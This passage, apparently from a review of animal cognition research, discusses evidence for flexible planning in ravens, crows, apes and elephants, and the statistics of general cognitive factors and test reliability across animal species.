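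A chimpanzee could build a nest suited to the coming night by responding to how cold it feels at dusk, because cold evenings are usually followed by cold nights (the correlation between the two temperatures was 0.71). In several comparisons, overnight weather explained the nests only slightly better than the weather during building, and the weather during building explained the direction of the slope much better. Al-Razi and colleagues say that their results are not conclusive evidence of anticipation. Even clear anticipation would not establish general planning, since all great apes build nests and may have inherited a tendency to build them thicker when certain cues predict a cold night.

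### How a brain might look along a path

Field studies cannot show whether an animal considers a route before it moves, but recordings from rats' brains come closer to showing this. Once researchers have mapped a rat's place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire at particular spots, they can work out from the cells' activity which place the brain is representing, usually the rat's current location.

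Johnson and Redish (2007) found that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, cells that represent the places ahead fired in order, first along one arm and then along the other. In another kind of sequence, called replay, cells fire in the order of a path the rat has taken, or in reverse, in a fraction of the time the rat took to run it. Replay often happens while the rat is resting.

In *Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded place cells in rats that had to keep returning to a "home" feeding site in an open arena. Before a rat set off for home, these cells tended to fire in a sequence leading from its current position to the home site. The sequence predicted the path the rat then took, even when it had never travelled between those two points. A chimpanzee faces a similar problem when it leaves a new nest for a fig tree.

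Replayed sequences are not always plans. Gillespie and colleagues (2021) gave rats a maze in which the rewarded arm kept changing. Replay more often represented arms that had been rewarding earlier and arms the rats had not visited recently, but it did not predict where they would go next. In that task, replay may have helped to preserve old memories rather than to select a route.

### Maps of pitch, evidence and value

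If these sequences can represent only places, they could support route planning but little else. Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a Non-Spatial Dimension by the Hippocampal–Entorhinal Circuit*, tested whether the hippocampal system can map something other than space. Rats used a joystick to raise the pitch of a tone and had to let go while the pitch was within a target range to get a reward. Many cells in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches. As the tone rose, the cells fired one after another, much as place cells do when a rat runs along a track.

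The tone rose faster on some trials than on others, and the cells' firing followed pitch more closely than elapsed time. Some of the same cells also represented places when the rats searched for food in an arena, so the brain does not use separate sets of cells for space and sound. The cells responded much less when the rats heard the tones without having to do anything, so the map seems to have depended on the pitch being useful to the rat.

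Later studies have found similar maps of other quantities. Nieh and colleagues (2021) had mice run along a virtual corridor and turn towards the side where they had seen more towers. Hippocampal cells fired at particular combinations of the mouse's position and the evidence it had gathered. Knudsen and Wallis (2021) found cells in monkeys that responded to particular combinations of several pictures' values, as though the values marked a location.

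To plan with a map, an animal must also be able to explore it in advance. In the tone experiment, the cells followed the pitch the rat was hearing, and the results did not show them representing upcoming pitches. Most evidence of non-spatial sequences in brain activity that depart from experience comes from humans. Liu and colleagues (2019) taught people a rule for rearranging pictures and measured their brain activity from outside the head while they rested. The activity represented the pictures in the order given by the rule rather than the order in which people had seen them.

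These findings suggest how a system for navigation could come to be used for other problems. If it can run through a series of places, it might also run through the steps of a tool task, provided that the animal has learned how each step leads to the next. *Why might animals remember?* similarly suggests that memory for past events may have needed relatively little new brain machinery if it mostly used existing capacities. Both ideas fit Mugan and MacIver's proposal that planning began with movement through space.

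However, a shared map does not imply a shared planner, because the hippocampus might supply information about places and tools to one mechanism that chooses routes and another that chooses tools. Researchers could test this by training the same rats on a maze and a non-spatial task, both of which require looking several steps ahead, and then interrupting the hippocampal sequences. If a single planner depends on those sequences, the rats should get worse at both tasks.

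## Tests with tools and tokens outside the natural repertoire

Jays hide food and chimpanzees visit fig trees in ordinary life, so success at either may come from a mechanism that evolved for that task. A transfer test of planning sets a problem in an unfamiliar domain. The right action is still useful only later and elsewhere, but an inherited routine for storing food or finding fruit should not produce it. Researchers can conclude less from failure than from success, because an animal that can plan may still fear the apparatus or not understand it.

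Most of these experiments are versions of the "spoon test", which the psychologist Endel Tulving took from an Estonian children's story. As Kabadayi retells it, a girl dreams of a party where only guests who have brought a spoon can eat the chocolate pudding. She has none, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. In the animal version, a tool or token replaces the spoon. The animal learns what the object is for and later has to choose it from other objects while the problem it solves is out of sight.

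### Stones, tokens and ravens

Kabadayi and Osvath chose tool use and bartering because neither comes naturally to ravens, and because other researchers had already tested apes and monkeys on both, which allowed a comparison. Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, four in each condition, because one male was too afraid of the tool apparatus and one female had not been trained to barter.

In the tool condition, each raven had five trials to learn that a stone of a certain size released food from an apparatus. It could then learn that the objects later used as distractors did not work. The next day the raven met the loaded apparatus without a stone, which gave it a reason to want one, and watched the experimenters take the apparatus away. An hour later, in a different place, it could take one object from a tray that held the stone and three distractors. The experimenters brought the apparatus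 back 15 minutes later. Each raven had 14 trials, but it faced the loaded apparatus without a tool only before the first.

The token was a bottle cap, and the ravens practised exchanging it for food 35 times. An experimenter then asked each raven for the token when it had none. An hour later, a person who had never bartered with the bird offered it three trays in quick succession, each with a token and three distractors, so it could collect three tokens in one trial. The usual trading partner appeared 15 minutes later, in a place the raven could not see from the trays. Each bird had 12 of these trials.

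The ravens chose the stone and then used it in an average of 11 out of 14 trials, or 78.6%. That average is rounded, and the birds' totals add up to 43 of 56 trials, or 77%. In her ninth trial, one female found a way to open the apparatus without a stone, which lowered the average, and Kabadayi and Osvath left her out of the later tool tests. With tokens, the ravens chose correctly 143 times out of 144 and exchanged 77.6% of the tokens they had taken.

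Three of the five ravens took part in both conditions and the other two in only one, so there were eight first trials. The birds chose the right object in all eight and used it in six. If each choice had been an independent random pick from four objects, the chance of getting all eight right would have been 1 in 65,536. Four of the five birds also succeeded in the first task they faced, before they had any experience of the delay.

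In an overnight version, the ravens waited 17 hours between choosing and using the object. They chose and used the stone in 88.8% of trials and the token in 95.8%, though each bird had only six trials per condition.

Before the overnight test, Kabadayi and Osvath ran one in which the tray also held a less attractive piece of food than the bird could get later. When the tray held no stone or token, every raven took this food every time. When it held one, they chose the stone over the food in 73.8% of trials and the token in 73.2%, even though they then had to wait 15 minutes for the better reward. In the last experiment, the ravens walked past the apparatus or the trading partner on the way to the tray and could use the object almost at once. They chose the stone or token every time.

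| Test | Stone chosen | Chosen stones used | Token chosen | Chosen tokens exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 43 of 50 | 143 of 144 | 111 of 143 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| 15-minute delay, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 30 of 31 | 41 of 56 | 37 of 41 |
| Short delay, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath interpret the rise from about 73% to 100% as showing that the ravens took the waiting time into account. A raven that merely liked the stone should have chosen it equally often whatever the delay.

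### How apes and monkeys did

Great apes have mostly succeeded at the tool version of the test. Bonobos and orangutans saved tools for up to 14 hours, and chimpanzees and orangutans have chosen a tool over immediate food. Long-tailed macaques failed, although they easily solved the same problem when the tool and the goal were both in view. Results from bartering are less consistent. According to Kabadayi, chimpanzees did badly in a 2008 study, succeeded in a 2013 study and did badly again in 2014, while Tonkean macaques and brown capuchins mostly failed. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), which reported the success, cautions that after so much training the apes might have picked the token because it had so often brought them food, without connecting the choice to the later exchange.

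### Did the ravens simply value the stone?

The same caution applies to the ravens. By the time they first chose from a tray, the stone had brought them food in five trials and the token had brought them food in 35, while the distractors had brought nothing. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf argued in 2017 that a raven that had come to value the stone would take it from the tray, even on the first trial, without thinking about the apparatus.

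*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Dickerson, Ainge and Seed showed children a problem, then offered them two objects that they valued highly, only one of which would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem. This suggests that the same children could have passed an ordinary spoon test, which offers one valued object among worthless ones, without foresight.

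Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, worked out how far learned value could go. His model extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule with conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, as a click does for an animal that a trainer has taught with a clicker. For the raven's stone, this takes two steps. The apparatus gains a learned value, w, because food follows it:

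Δw = α(u − w)

Here u is the inborn value of the food and α is the speed of learning. The raven's tendency to take the stone, v, then grows because the apparatus follows the stone:

Δv = α(w − v)

The chance of taking an object depends on how its v compares with those of the other objects on the tray:

P(stone) = eᵛ / (sum of eᵛ for all the objects)

Lind set u at 6, α at 0.2 and every starting v at 1. If w starts at 0 and we leave out the small costs and extra behaviours in his program, five rewarded trials raise v for the stone to about 1.9. After 35 trials, v for the token is almost 6. Five unrewarded encounters with a distractor lower its v to about 0.33. A simulated raven would then take the stone on its first trial 62% of the time and the token 99% of the time. The chance that all eight first choices are right would be about one in seven. That is much more likely than one in 65,536,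 though not the most likely result, so the first trials are poor evidence against learned value.

Lind's full simulation, with 500 virtual animals, reproduced the main pattern in the ravens' results: performance was high at first, dropped when there was food on the tray and rose to nearly perfect at the end. With the same settings, it also reproduced the results of the 2006 experiment with bonobos and orangutans, including their lower success rate. The apes had less training than the ravens and no chance to learn beforehand that the distractors were useless. So ravens may match or beat apes partly because experimenters prepared them differently.

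A simulated raven that learns by the ordinary Rescorla–Wagner rule learns only from immediate rewards. Taking a stone produces no food at that moment, so the raven never comes to prefer the stone and takes the food on the tray more and more often.

The model does not match all the results. The virtual ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did, which Lind attributes to the real birds' long experience of people and experiments. With tokens, the virtual birds almost never took the small food reward, whereas the real ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials. In a control in the ape experiment, apes got food for bringing back the tool without having to use it. They brought it in only 2 of 16 trials, far fewer than the model predicted, but this control used only new apes, and Lind finds it hard to interpret.

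Kabadayi and Osvath can point to the effect of the delay, since a fixed liking for the stone would not change with the waiting time. Lind answers that the tests rewarded the choice differently. When the delay was long, a raven got no food the first time it picked up the stone, only when it picked it up again later. In the last experiment, each choice led straight to food. The birds in that experiment had also just walked past the apparatus or trading partner, and had by then collected many more rewards. To show that ravens consider the delay itself, experimenters would have to vary only the waiting time.

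Another possible explanation of the delay effect, which Kabadayi calls speculation, is that seeing the tray reminds a raven of the whole task, including the wait. This would involve more than a liking for the stone, but the memory would come from seeing the tray rather than from searching through possible futures.

The experimenters, Osvath and Kabadayi, replied to the criticism in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of the senses, in domains for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind points out that his virtual ravens meet this definition, although they cannot imagine an outcome or compare one future with another. The definition is too loose to settle the dispute. If planning means choosing an action because of its expected effect on a later goal, the virtual ravens don't plan. They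 would take the stone even after watching someone smash the apparatus, and no one tested whether the real ravens would do the same.

Osvath and Kabadayi (2019), in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time*, objected that proponents of a theory of two separate systems for thinking about time had misdescribed the raven results. Hampton (2019), however, stated in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the raven study does not demonstrate planning, and called for experiments that directly test other explanations. If researchers have read too much into the ape results, then showing that ravens perform as well as apes does not show that ravens plan.

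Learned value would explain the ravens' choice of an object equally well whether it was a stone or a bottle cap. If Lind is right, their success is evidence of a general ability, but not of planning.

### Crows that had to match the tool to the task

The clearest way to control for reward history is to offer several objects that have all earned food and vary which one will be useful. Boeckle and colleagues did this with New Caledonian crows, using a design they registered in advance. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf, two critics of the raven study, and Clayton, who had worked on the jays.

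The crows learned to use a stick to get food out of a tube, to drop a stone onto a collapsing platform and to put a hooked stick into a dispenser. They then learned a routine that used only the tube. A crow saw the loaded tube for one minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later, it could choose from a box containing the stick, the stone, the hooked stick, a ball and a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and the crow could take what it had chosen to the tube.

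The experimenters varied the food to make the crows attend to what would come next. In some trials the tube held meat, which the crows preferred, so the stick was the best choice. In others the tube held apple and the box contained meat, so the crow did better to take the meat. Nine crows began training, but three did not learn to use the tools well enough and two did not master the routine, which left four.

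In the test, the crows saw the platform and the dispenser in alternate trials, five of each. They had never been through the routine with either one. A crow that chose by past reward should have taken the stick, which had brought it the most food during the routine. One crow, Neptune, chose the right tool in 9 of 10 trials, and two others, Triton and Uranus, did so in 7. The fourth, Saturn, scored 3, close to the average of 2 expected from random choice among five objects.

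The crows may have learned in training to ignore the ball and the apple, which would leave three options. A crow choosing at random among those three would score at least 7 only about 2% of the time. If it had also stopped considering the stick and chose at random between the stone and the hook, it would score at least 7 about 17% of the time and at least 9 about 1% of the time. In that case, only Neptune's score is convincing. But a crow would need some reason to stop considering the tool that had worked best for it, and Boeckle and colleagues found no sign of learning during the test.

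These results rule out a fixed preference for one tool. They are weaker evidence against a more flexible association, in which the sight of the platform reminds the crow of the stone and the stone still seems attractive five minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely exclude associative learning, and suggest a control in which the crow sees the experimenters remove or destroy the apparatus. A crow that is planning should then take the apple instead. De Mahy, Esteve and Santariello published a critique, *New test, old problems*, in 2021. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* (2021) that the critique ignored key aspects of what the task required of the birds.

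Other work makes it more plausible that the crows kept the hidden apparatus in mind. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019), crows had to use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others.

The crow experiment is better evidence of planning than the raven one, but worse evidence of generality, because these crows naturally use tools. The particular actions were new, since nobody has seen them use stones as tools in the wild and the hook in this experiment only had to go into a slot. But the crows were still using tools, and every trial involved food.

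### Elephants at a forked tube

In a spoon test, the animal knows which problem is coming, so there is one correct way to prepare. People can also prepare when they do not know what will happen. Redshaw and Suddendorf tested this ability by dropping a reward into a tube that forks into two openings at the bottom. The reward can come out of either opening, so the only way to be sure of catching it is to cover both. Four-year-old children do so immediately and consistently, but two-year-olds and most great apes cover one opening and miss half the time.

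Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave the test to twelve elephants in Thailand. Each elephant first learned to catch food from a straight tube. It then had at least 177 trials alone with the forked tube and at least 180 beside a partner. An elephant could cover both openings by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest of the trunk under the other.

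Eight of the twelve elephants covered both openings at least once, but only one, a 16-year-old female called Nammei, did so at all regularly. She first did it after 205 trials. From then on she covered both on her own in 89 of 192 trials (46%), and she got the food in 61.5% of the 192, significantly more than half. An animal that had understood the problem should not have needed 205 trials, and Hope and colleagues think she probably learned by trial and error. Her tendency to curve her trunk even when she covered only one opening may also have helped.

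The pairs got the food in 60.1% of trials. Hope and colleagues count this as collective intelligence in its most basic form, because a pair did better than one elephant covering one side. But it is not evidence of coordination, because two elephants each picking an opening at random would cover both in half of trials and, if they never fumbled, get the food in 75%. The real pairs covered both in only 35%. The food could not be shared, and some elephants competed for the same opening.

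Hope and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the elephants planned for both outcomes, either alone or together. But the test may have suited elephants poorly. When the food fell into the curve of Nammei's trunk instead of at the tip, she caught it only 48% of the time, so covering both openings could raise her success from 50% to about 74% at best. An elephant may also eat 250 kilograms of food in a day, so it may have little reason to make an awkward movement for a few more pieces of apple.

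Chimpanzees' results have also varied with the circumstances. Hope and colleagues cite unpublished work in which four of 21 chimpanzees covered both openings on their first trial. They also cite another experiment, in which chimpanzees steadied two trays more often when a falling rock could hit either one than when they could tell which it would hit. Failure at the forked tube is therefore weak evidence that a species cannot prepare for more than one outcome.

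### Did the ravens leave the caching domain?

The raven study was meant to test planning outside caching, yet the birds kept their stones and tokens by caching them. They had not cached these objects before the first trials, and Kabadayi and Osvath cite this as a sign that the ravens had not practised the solution.

To pass the test, a raven has to choose the stone, keep it for 15 minutes or 17 hours, and use it when the apparatus returns. The value it has learned to attach to the stone can explain the choice. A tendency to hide valuable things and remember where they are can explain the keeping, and if so, the caching is unusual only in the object hidden. Training can explain the use. An animal with these three dispositions would pass even if it never connected the stone on the tray with the apparatus to come.

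This doesn't prove that the ravens' success was specialised, because a general planner also has to act with whatever behaviour it possesses. People are good at handling objects, but that doesn't make packing a suitcase the night before a trip an instinct. Destroying the apparatus in front of the ravens would help show whether they hide the stone because they expect to need it. They should hide a valued stone just as readily if the caching account is right, but lose interest in it if they hide it for later use.

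An animal can keep a tool for later without a caching habit. The bonobos and orangutans, which do not live on stored food, took their tools out of the test room and brought them back hours later. But apes have a different advantage in tool tests, because wild chimpanzees and orangutans use tools. Neither apes nor ravens naturally barter with people, and bartering is the task chimpanzees have done worst at. The elephants have no caching habit either, but they faced a different problem, so their results do not provide the missing comparison.

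### A stronger test

A better experiment would test the same animals in several unrelated domains. Suppose twelve ravens face problems of food, warmth and safety. Each problem has two devices and two objects, and each object works only one device. For food, one peg opens a red box and another opens a blue one. For warmth, each object switches on a different heater beside a cold perch. For safety, each object closes a different door against a dominant neighbour.

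Each bird would first learn what every object does, using the two objects in a pair equally often and with equal results. The experimenters would check that it picks both equally often when no device is coming. Reward history then couldn't guide its choice. Because the bird would choose only within a pair, the experimenters also wouldn't have to decide how much warmth matches the value of a piece of meat.

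The birds would then learn to see a device, wait and choose an object, as the crows did, but they would practise only with a separate device that gives food. In the test, a bird would see both devices of a pair, and the experimenters would carry one away for good while the bird watched. A few minutes later, in another compartment, the bird would choose between the two objects. If its choice depends on whatever it noticed last, it should favour the object for the device that was removed, whereas a bird that plans should take the object for the device that remains.

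Each bird would drop its chosen object through a slot and get it back when the remaining device became available, so that it never had to cache or guard the object. In a second version, the birds could keep the objects themselves. Comparing the two versions would show whether their success depends on caching.

Only the first trial in each domain would count. A bird choosing at random would be right half the time, so if all twelve birds chose at random, ten or more would be right in a given domain about 2% of the time. Each bird would have a one in eight chance of being right in all three domains, and five or more birds would manage that about 1% of the time. Each bird's scores across the domains matter because good averages in each domain could come from different birds.

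Researchers should also give the same test to a species that does not store food. Parrots are a natural choice. Like corvids, they are nicknamed "feathered apes" (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022, *Recent developments in parrot cognition*), and when Kabadayi finished his thesis in 2017, the planning experiments had covered only primates and corvids. Kabadayi also found that four species of parrot did much worse than ravens and crows at reaching around a transparent barrier for food, partly because they liked to explore the barrier. Parrots might therefore fail a planning test because they lack restraint, which is a reason to leave tempting food off the tray.

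| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ravens and parrots succeed in all three domains | Planning that is general and does not depend on a caching habit |
| Ravens succeed in all three, parrots in none | General planning in ravens, possibly linked to caching, unless the test suits parrots badly |
| Ravens succeed only with food | Planning confined to food |
| Ravens succeed only when they can hide the object | A caching mechanism applied to new objects |
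| Ravens choose the object for the device that has gone | An association with whatever they saw last |

Such an experiment would be slow and would need many birds. The raven study lasted three years with five birds, and only four of the nine crows completed training. If ravens dropped out at the same rate, experimenters would need to start with 27 to finish with 12.

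## Whether skill at one task predicts skill at another

If two tasks depend on one mechanism, and that mechanism works better in some animals than in others, skill at one task should predict skill at the other. Researchers have used this reasoning to study learning and memory by giving a group of animals a battery of tasks. It also applies to planning. If ravens used one planner for food, warmth and safety, the birds that did best in one domain should also tend to do best in the others.

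This reasoning can fail in both directions. If every raven in a group had an equally good general planner, their scores would differ only through luck and distraction, and a bird's score on one task would not predict its score on another. If each raven had ten separate mechanisms but some birds were ill, the sick birds would do worse at everything, and all the scores would correlate. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a general factor describes a group of individuals and does not measure how general any one of them is.

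### How researchers calculate a general factor

A correlation, r, of 1 means that one score predicts another perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it does not help predict the other. Researchers often use principal component analysis to summarise the correlations in a battery of k tasks. They rescale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance k. The first component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from animal to animal, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

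If every pair of tasks has the same positive correlation, each task gets the weight 1/√k, and the variance of the first component is

(1/k) × [k + k(k − 1)r] = 1 + (k − 1)r

The first k in the brackets comes from the variances of the tasks, and the rest comes from the correlations between them. Dividing by the total variance gives the share that the component explains:

share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

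| Correlation between tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.185 | 46% | 35% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 44% | 37% |

A factor of ordinary size can rest on weak correlations. With five tasks, the first component explains 20% of the variance if the tasks are uncorrelated, and about 35% if they correlate at 0.185. Two tasks that correlate at 0.185 share only about 3% of their variance (0.185² ≈ 0.034). According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers often use the name g for a factor that explains more than 30% of the variance and to which every task contributes positively. Any three tasks would meet the first condition, even if they were unrelated.

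Small samples inflate the share further, because the first component also picks up accidental correlations. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the scores many times and accepting a factor only if it explains more variance than the first factor does in 95% of the shuffles.

Factor analysis is related to principal component analysis but counts only the variance that tasks share. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation, a single factor explains a share of the total variance equal to that correlation. For five tasks that correlate at 0.185, that share is 18.5%, whereas the first principal component explains 35%. Studies of animals report both kinds of percentage, but the two are not comparable.

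Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, averaged 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and got 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They regard this as relatively weak support for general intelligence. A later analysis extended their data, which cover four kinds of mammal, seven of bird and one fish, and found a general factor that explained 30% of the variance. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, cite that result in arguing that general ability may exist in every animal with an organised nervous system. The two figures are compatible, because if seven tasks all correlated at 0.185, their first component would explain 30% of the variance. The disagreement is mostly about how strongly correlations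 of this size support general intelligence.

### How unreliable tests hide a correlation

An animal's score depends partly on luck and on how attentive it is that day. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between animals. Noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

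If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is half the true one, so an observed 0.185 would mean a true correlation of 0.37.

Many tests of animal cognition may be unreliable. Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, combined 44 studies of 25 species to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between individuals. The averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.28, depending on the analysis, compared with 0.37 for animal personality traits. An animal's score on one task may predict its score on a different task about as well as it predicts its next score on the same task. This comparison is rough, because the averages come from different sets of studies and use different statistics. Even so, a low correlation between two tasks is poor evidence that they depend on separate abilities.

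However, researchers cannot simply correct every correlation upwards. If both tests had a reliability of 0.15, an observed correlation of 0.185 would imply a true correlation of about 1.2, which is impossible. The tests behind Poirier and colleagues' average may have been more reliable than that. Noise shared between tests may also have strengthened the correlation, as when a hungry animal takes both on the same morning. To correct a correlation soundly, researchers need to measure the reliability of their own tests on their own animals.

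### Mice, pheasants and pigeons

Laboratory mice have provided some of the most consistent evidence for a general factor. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes an experiment in which 56 mice took five tests of learning: fear conditioning, passive avoidance, path integration, odour discrimination and spatial navigation. The experimenters chose a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ enough to study. Mice that did well in one test tended to do well in the others, and a single factor explained 38% of the differences. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report that the figure was 38–43% in several experiments of this kind. If those percentages are for first components, the average correlations between tests were about 0.22 to 0.29.

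The choice of tasks can decide whether a factor appears. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, gave nine tasks to 31 pheasant chicks they had raised in the same conditions. The chicks had to learn colours and positions, adjust when the rewarded colour changed, tear paper to reach a worm and go round to the open end of a transparent tube. The nine tasks together produced no significant factor. Of the 84 possible sets of six tasks, 14 did produce one, which explained between 28% and 35% of the variance. A team that had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants. The chicks were not even very consistent across versions of the same kind of task.

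Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons aged 1 to 18. The birds had to learn which pictures went together, remember a colour for up to eight seconds, adjust as the rewarded colour switched back and forth, and peck quickly at a target when it lit up. An analysis of all four tasks produced two components of similar size (36% and 32% of the variance), and some tasks counted negatively towards each. Flaim and Blaisdell then left out the speed test because it could not separate the time a bird took to decide from the time it took to move. Without it, every measure contributed positively to the first component, which explained 44–45% of the variance.

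Flaim and Blaisdell call this component "g-like", but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis had only four measures, two of them from the same memory task, and the component would have explained 25% of the variance even if the four were unrelated. Halfway through training, the correlations between the measures averaged about 0.22. The formula gives 42% for that average, which is close to the actual figure. Picture learning contributed little to the component, and no correlation between tasks remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

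### Apes, monkeys and jays

Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt to deal with unreliable tests in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*. They tested 43 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo every two weeks in two phases, for 28 rounds in all. Most of the tests had a reliability of about 0.75, but the one that involved choosing between five and seven pieces of food had a reliability of only about 0.5. More than three-quarters of the reliable variation came from lasting differences between the apes, and the rest from how each ape was doing on the day.

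Bohn and colleagues then estimated how the apes' abilities correlated after accounting for measurement error. In the first phase, the only substantial correlation was between choosing the larger amount of food and inferring, from the silence when an experimenter shook an empty cup, that the food was in the other cup. This correlation appeared again in the second phase, along with four more. Part of the increase came from a new task, in which an ape could take one pellet at once or wait 20 seconds for two. Following a person's gaze correlated little with most of the other tasks. The apes therefore seem to have used some of the same abilities in different tasks, but not one ability in all of them.

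Many tasks draw on executive functions, so a common ability might be found there. Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, gave 55 sanctuary chimpanzees three tests each of inhibition, working memory and shifting attention. In the inhibition tests, a chimpanzee could see food it could not reach and had to choose an opaque container instead. Correlations between tests were low to moderate, and the three tests of each function did not form a common factor.

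Völter and colleagues looked for a factor across all three functions in the 48 chimpanzees with complete data, after dropping three tests whose scores did not suit the method. One factor explained 19% of the variance. The shifting tests and the remaining memory test contributed positively to it, but the inhibition tests did not. A two-factor model fitted about equally well. The sample was large for a study of chimpanzees, but Völter and colleagues cite advice that stable correlations need close to 250 individuals. For now, we should not assume that an ape that shows restraint in one planning test will show it in another.

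In *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, Wen, Malchin and colleagues (2026) tested six rhesus macaques over 338 sessions, with four touchscreen tasks in every session. After removing the differences between animals, they found an average correlation of only 0.024 between measures from different tasks. This correlation measures whether a monkey that did better than usual on one task also did better than usual on another in the same session, not whether the monkeys that were best at one task were best at the others. One macaque did outperform the group on all four tasks, while others had particular weaknesses, but six animals are too few to establish a general pattern. The scores also yielded four largely separate factors, which Wen and colleagues present as a hypothesis to test in larger samples.

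*Waiting for a better possibility* (Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton, 2022) tested self-control in ten Eurasian jays by measuring how long they would wait for food they preferred. The birds also did five other tasks, which covered spatial memory, spatial relations and learning. Performance on these tasks correlated significantly with the ability to wait, according to Karl Landsteiner University (2022). With ten birds, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, so a study this small can detect only a strong relationship and will tend to overestimate its strength. In pinyon jays, by contrast, patience in a choice test did not predict how much the birds cached. The studies used different species and tests of patience, but together they raise the possibility that self-control is related to other laboratory skills and not to caching.

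Researchers have also looked for a general factor in the differences between species. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, conclude that primate species differ mainly in general ability. Amici and colleagues, however, cite a comparison of long-tailed macaques and olive baboons in which a general factor could not explain the differences. Even a clear general factor between species would not show that tasks share a mechanism. Larger mammal species have both longer legs and larger hearts, but legs and hearts do different jobs. Similarly, a species with a larger brain could be better at two tasks because two separate mechanisms had both grown. This is one reason to study differences within a single species. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) did so in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, giving a large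 battery of tasks to cotton-top tamarins.

### Other explanations for positive correlations

Weak positive correlations fit Burkart and colleagues' mixture of modules and general learning, but they also fit several other explanations. The simplest is that many tasks in a battery test associative learning in different forms. In the honeybee study, for example, the bees learned which colour or smell came with sugar, then learned the reverse, and then had to learn that either of two stimuli brought sugar but both together did not. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that one factor explained 46.8% of the variance for colours and 52.3% for smells.

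That factor was almost the same as the score on the first and simplest task, correlating with it at 0.94 for colours and 0.997 for smells. The samples were also small, at roughly 29 and 21 bees. Different bees took the two versions, so the data cannot show whether a bee that learns colours quickly also learns smells quickly.

In a planning test, ravens' scores with the stone and the token could correlate even if no raven had planned ahead. If the birds chose both objects for their learned value, as Lind argues, the fastest learners would do best with both.

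Motivation could have a similar effect, since a hungry or confident animal may try harder at everything. *Individual differences in zebra finch cognition* found that visual, structural and auditory learning seemed to rely on something in common, but could not determine whether this was general intelligence or motivation. Bohn and colleagues tested their apes repeatedly, so passing moods are unlikely to explain the results. However, repeated tests cannot distinguish an ape that is always keen to take part from one with a lasting ability, and Bohn and colleagues accept that lasting differences in attention or motivation may explain the correlations. Appetite is a less likely explanation for the mice's results, because fear conditioning and passive avoidance depend on learning what is unpleasant.

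A third possibility is that scores on different tasks correlate because some animals are healthier than others. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the general factor in insects may partly reflect the overall quality of the nervous system. If a brain consists mostly of one type of neuron, a virus or harmful mutation that affects that type will damage many abilities at once. Ageing could have a similar effect in other animals. The older pigeons scored lower on the component to which picture learning and speed contributed most. If poor health links the tasks, scores should also correlate with measures that require little thought, such as grip strength.

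Abilities may also begin separately and strengthen one another as an animal grows up. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, a study of dogs, suggests that animals that explore more encounter more problems and learn from them, which gradually improves their abilities in general. Bohn and colleagues likewise found that apes performed better if they had spent more of their lives in research.

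A small amount of this mutual help is enough. Suppose that two skills start out unrelated, with equal variance, and that a fraction m of each is then added to the other. Their correlation becomes

r = 2m / (1 + m²)

If m is 0.1, the correlation r is about 0.2, slightly above the average Poirier and colleagues found. This explanation predicts that correlations are weak in young animals and grow with age. If the tasks instead shared a mechanism from the start, performance on them should be correlated early on.

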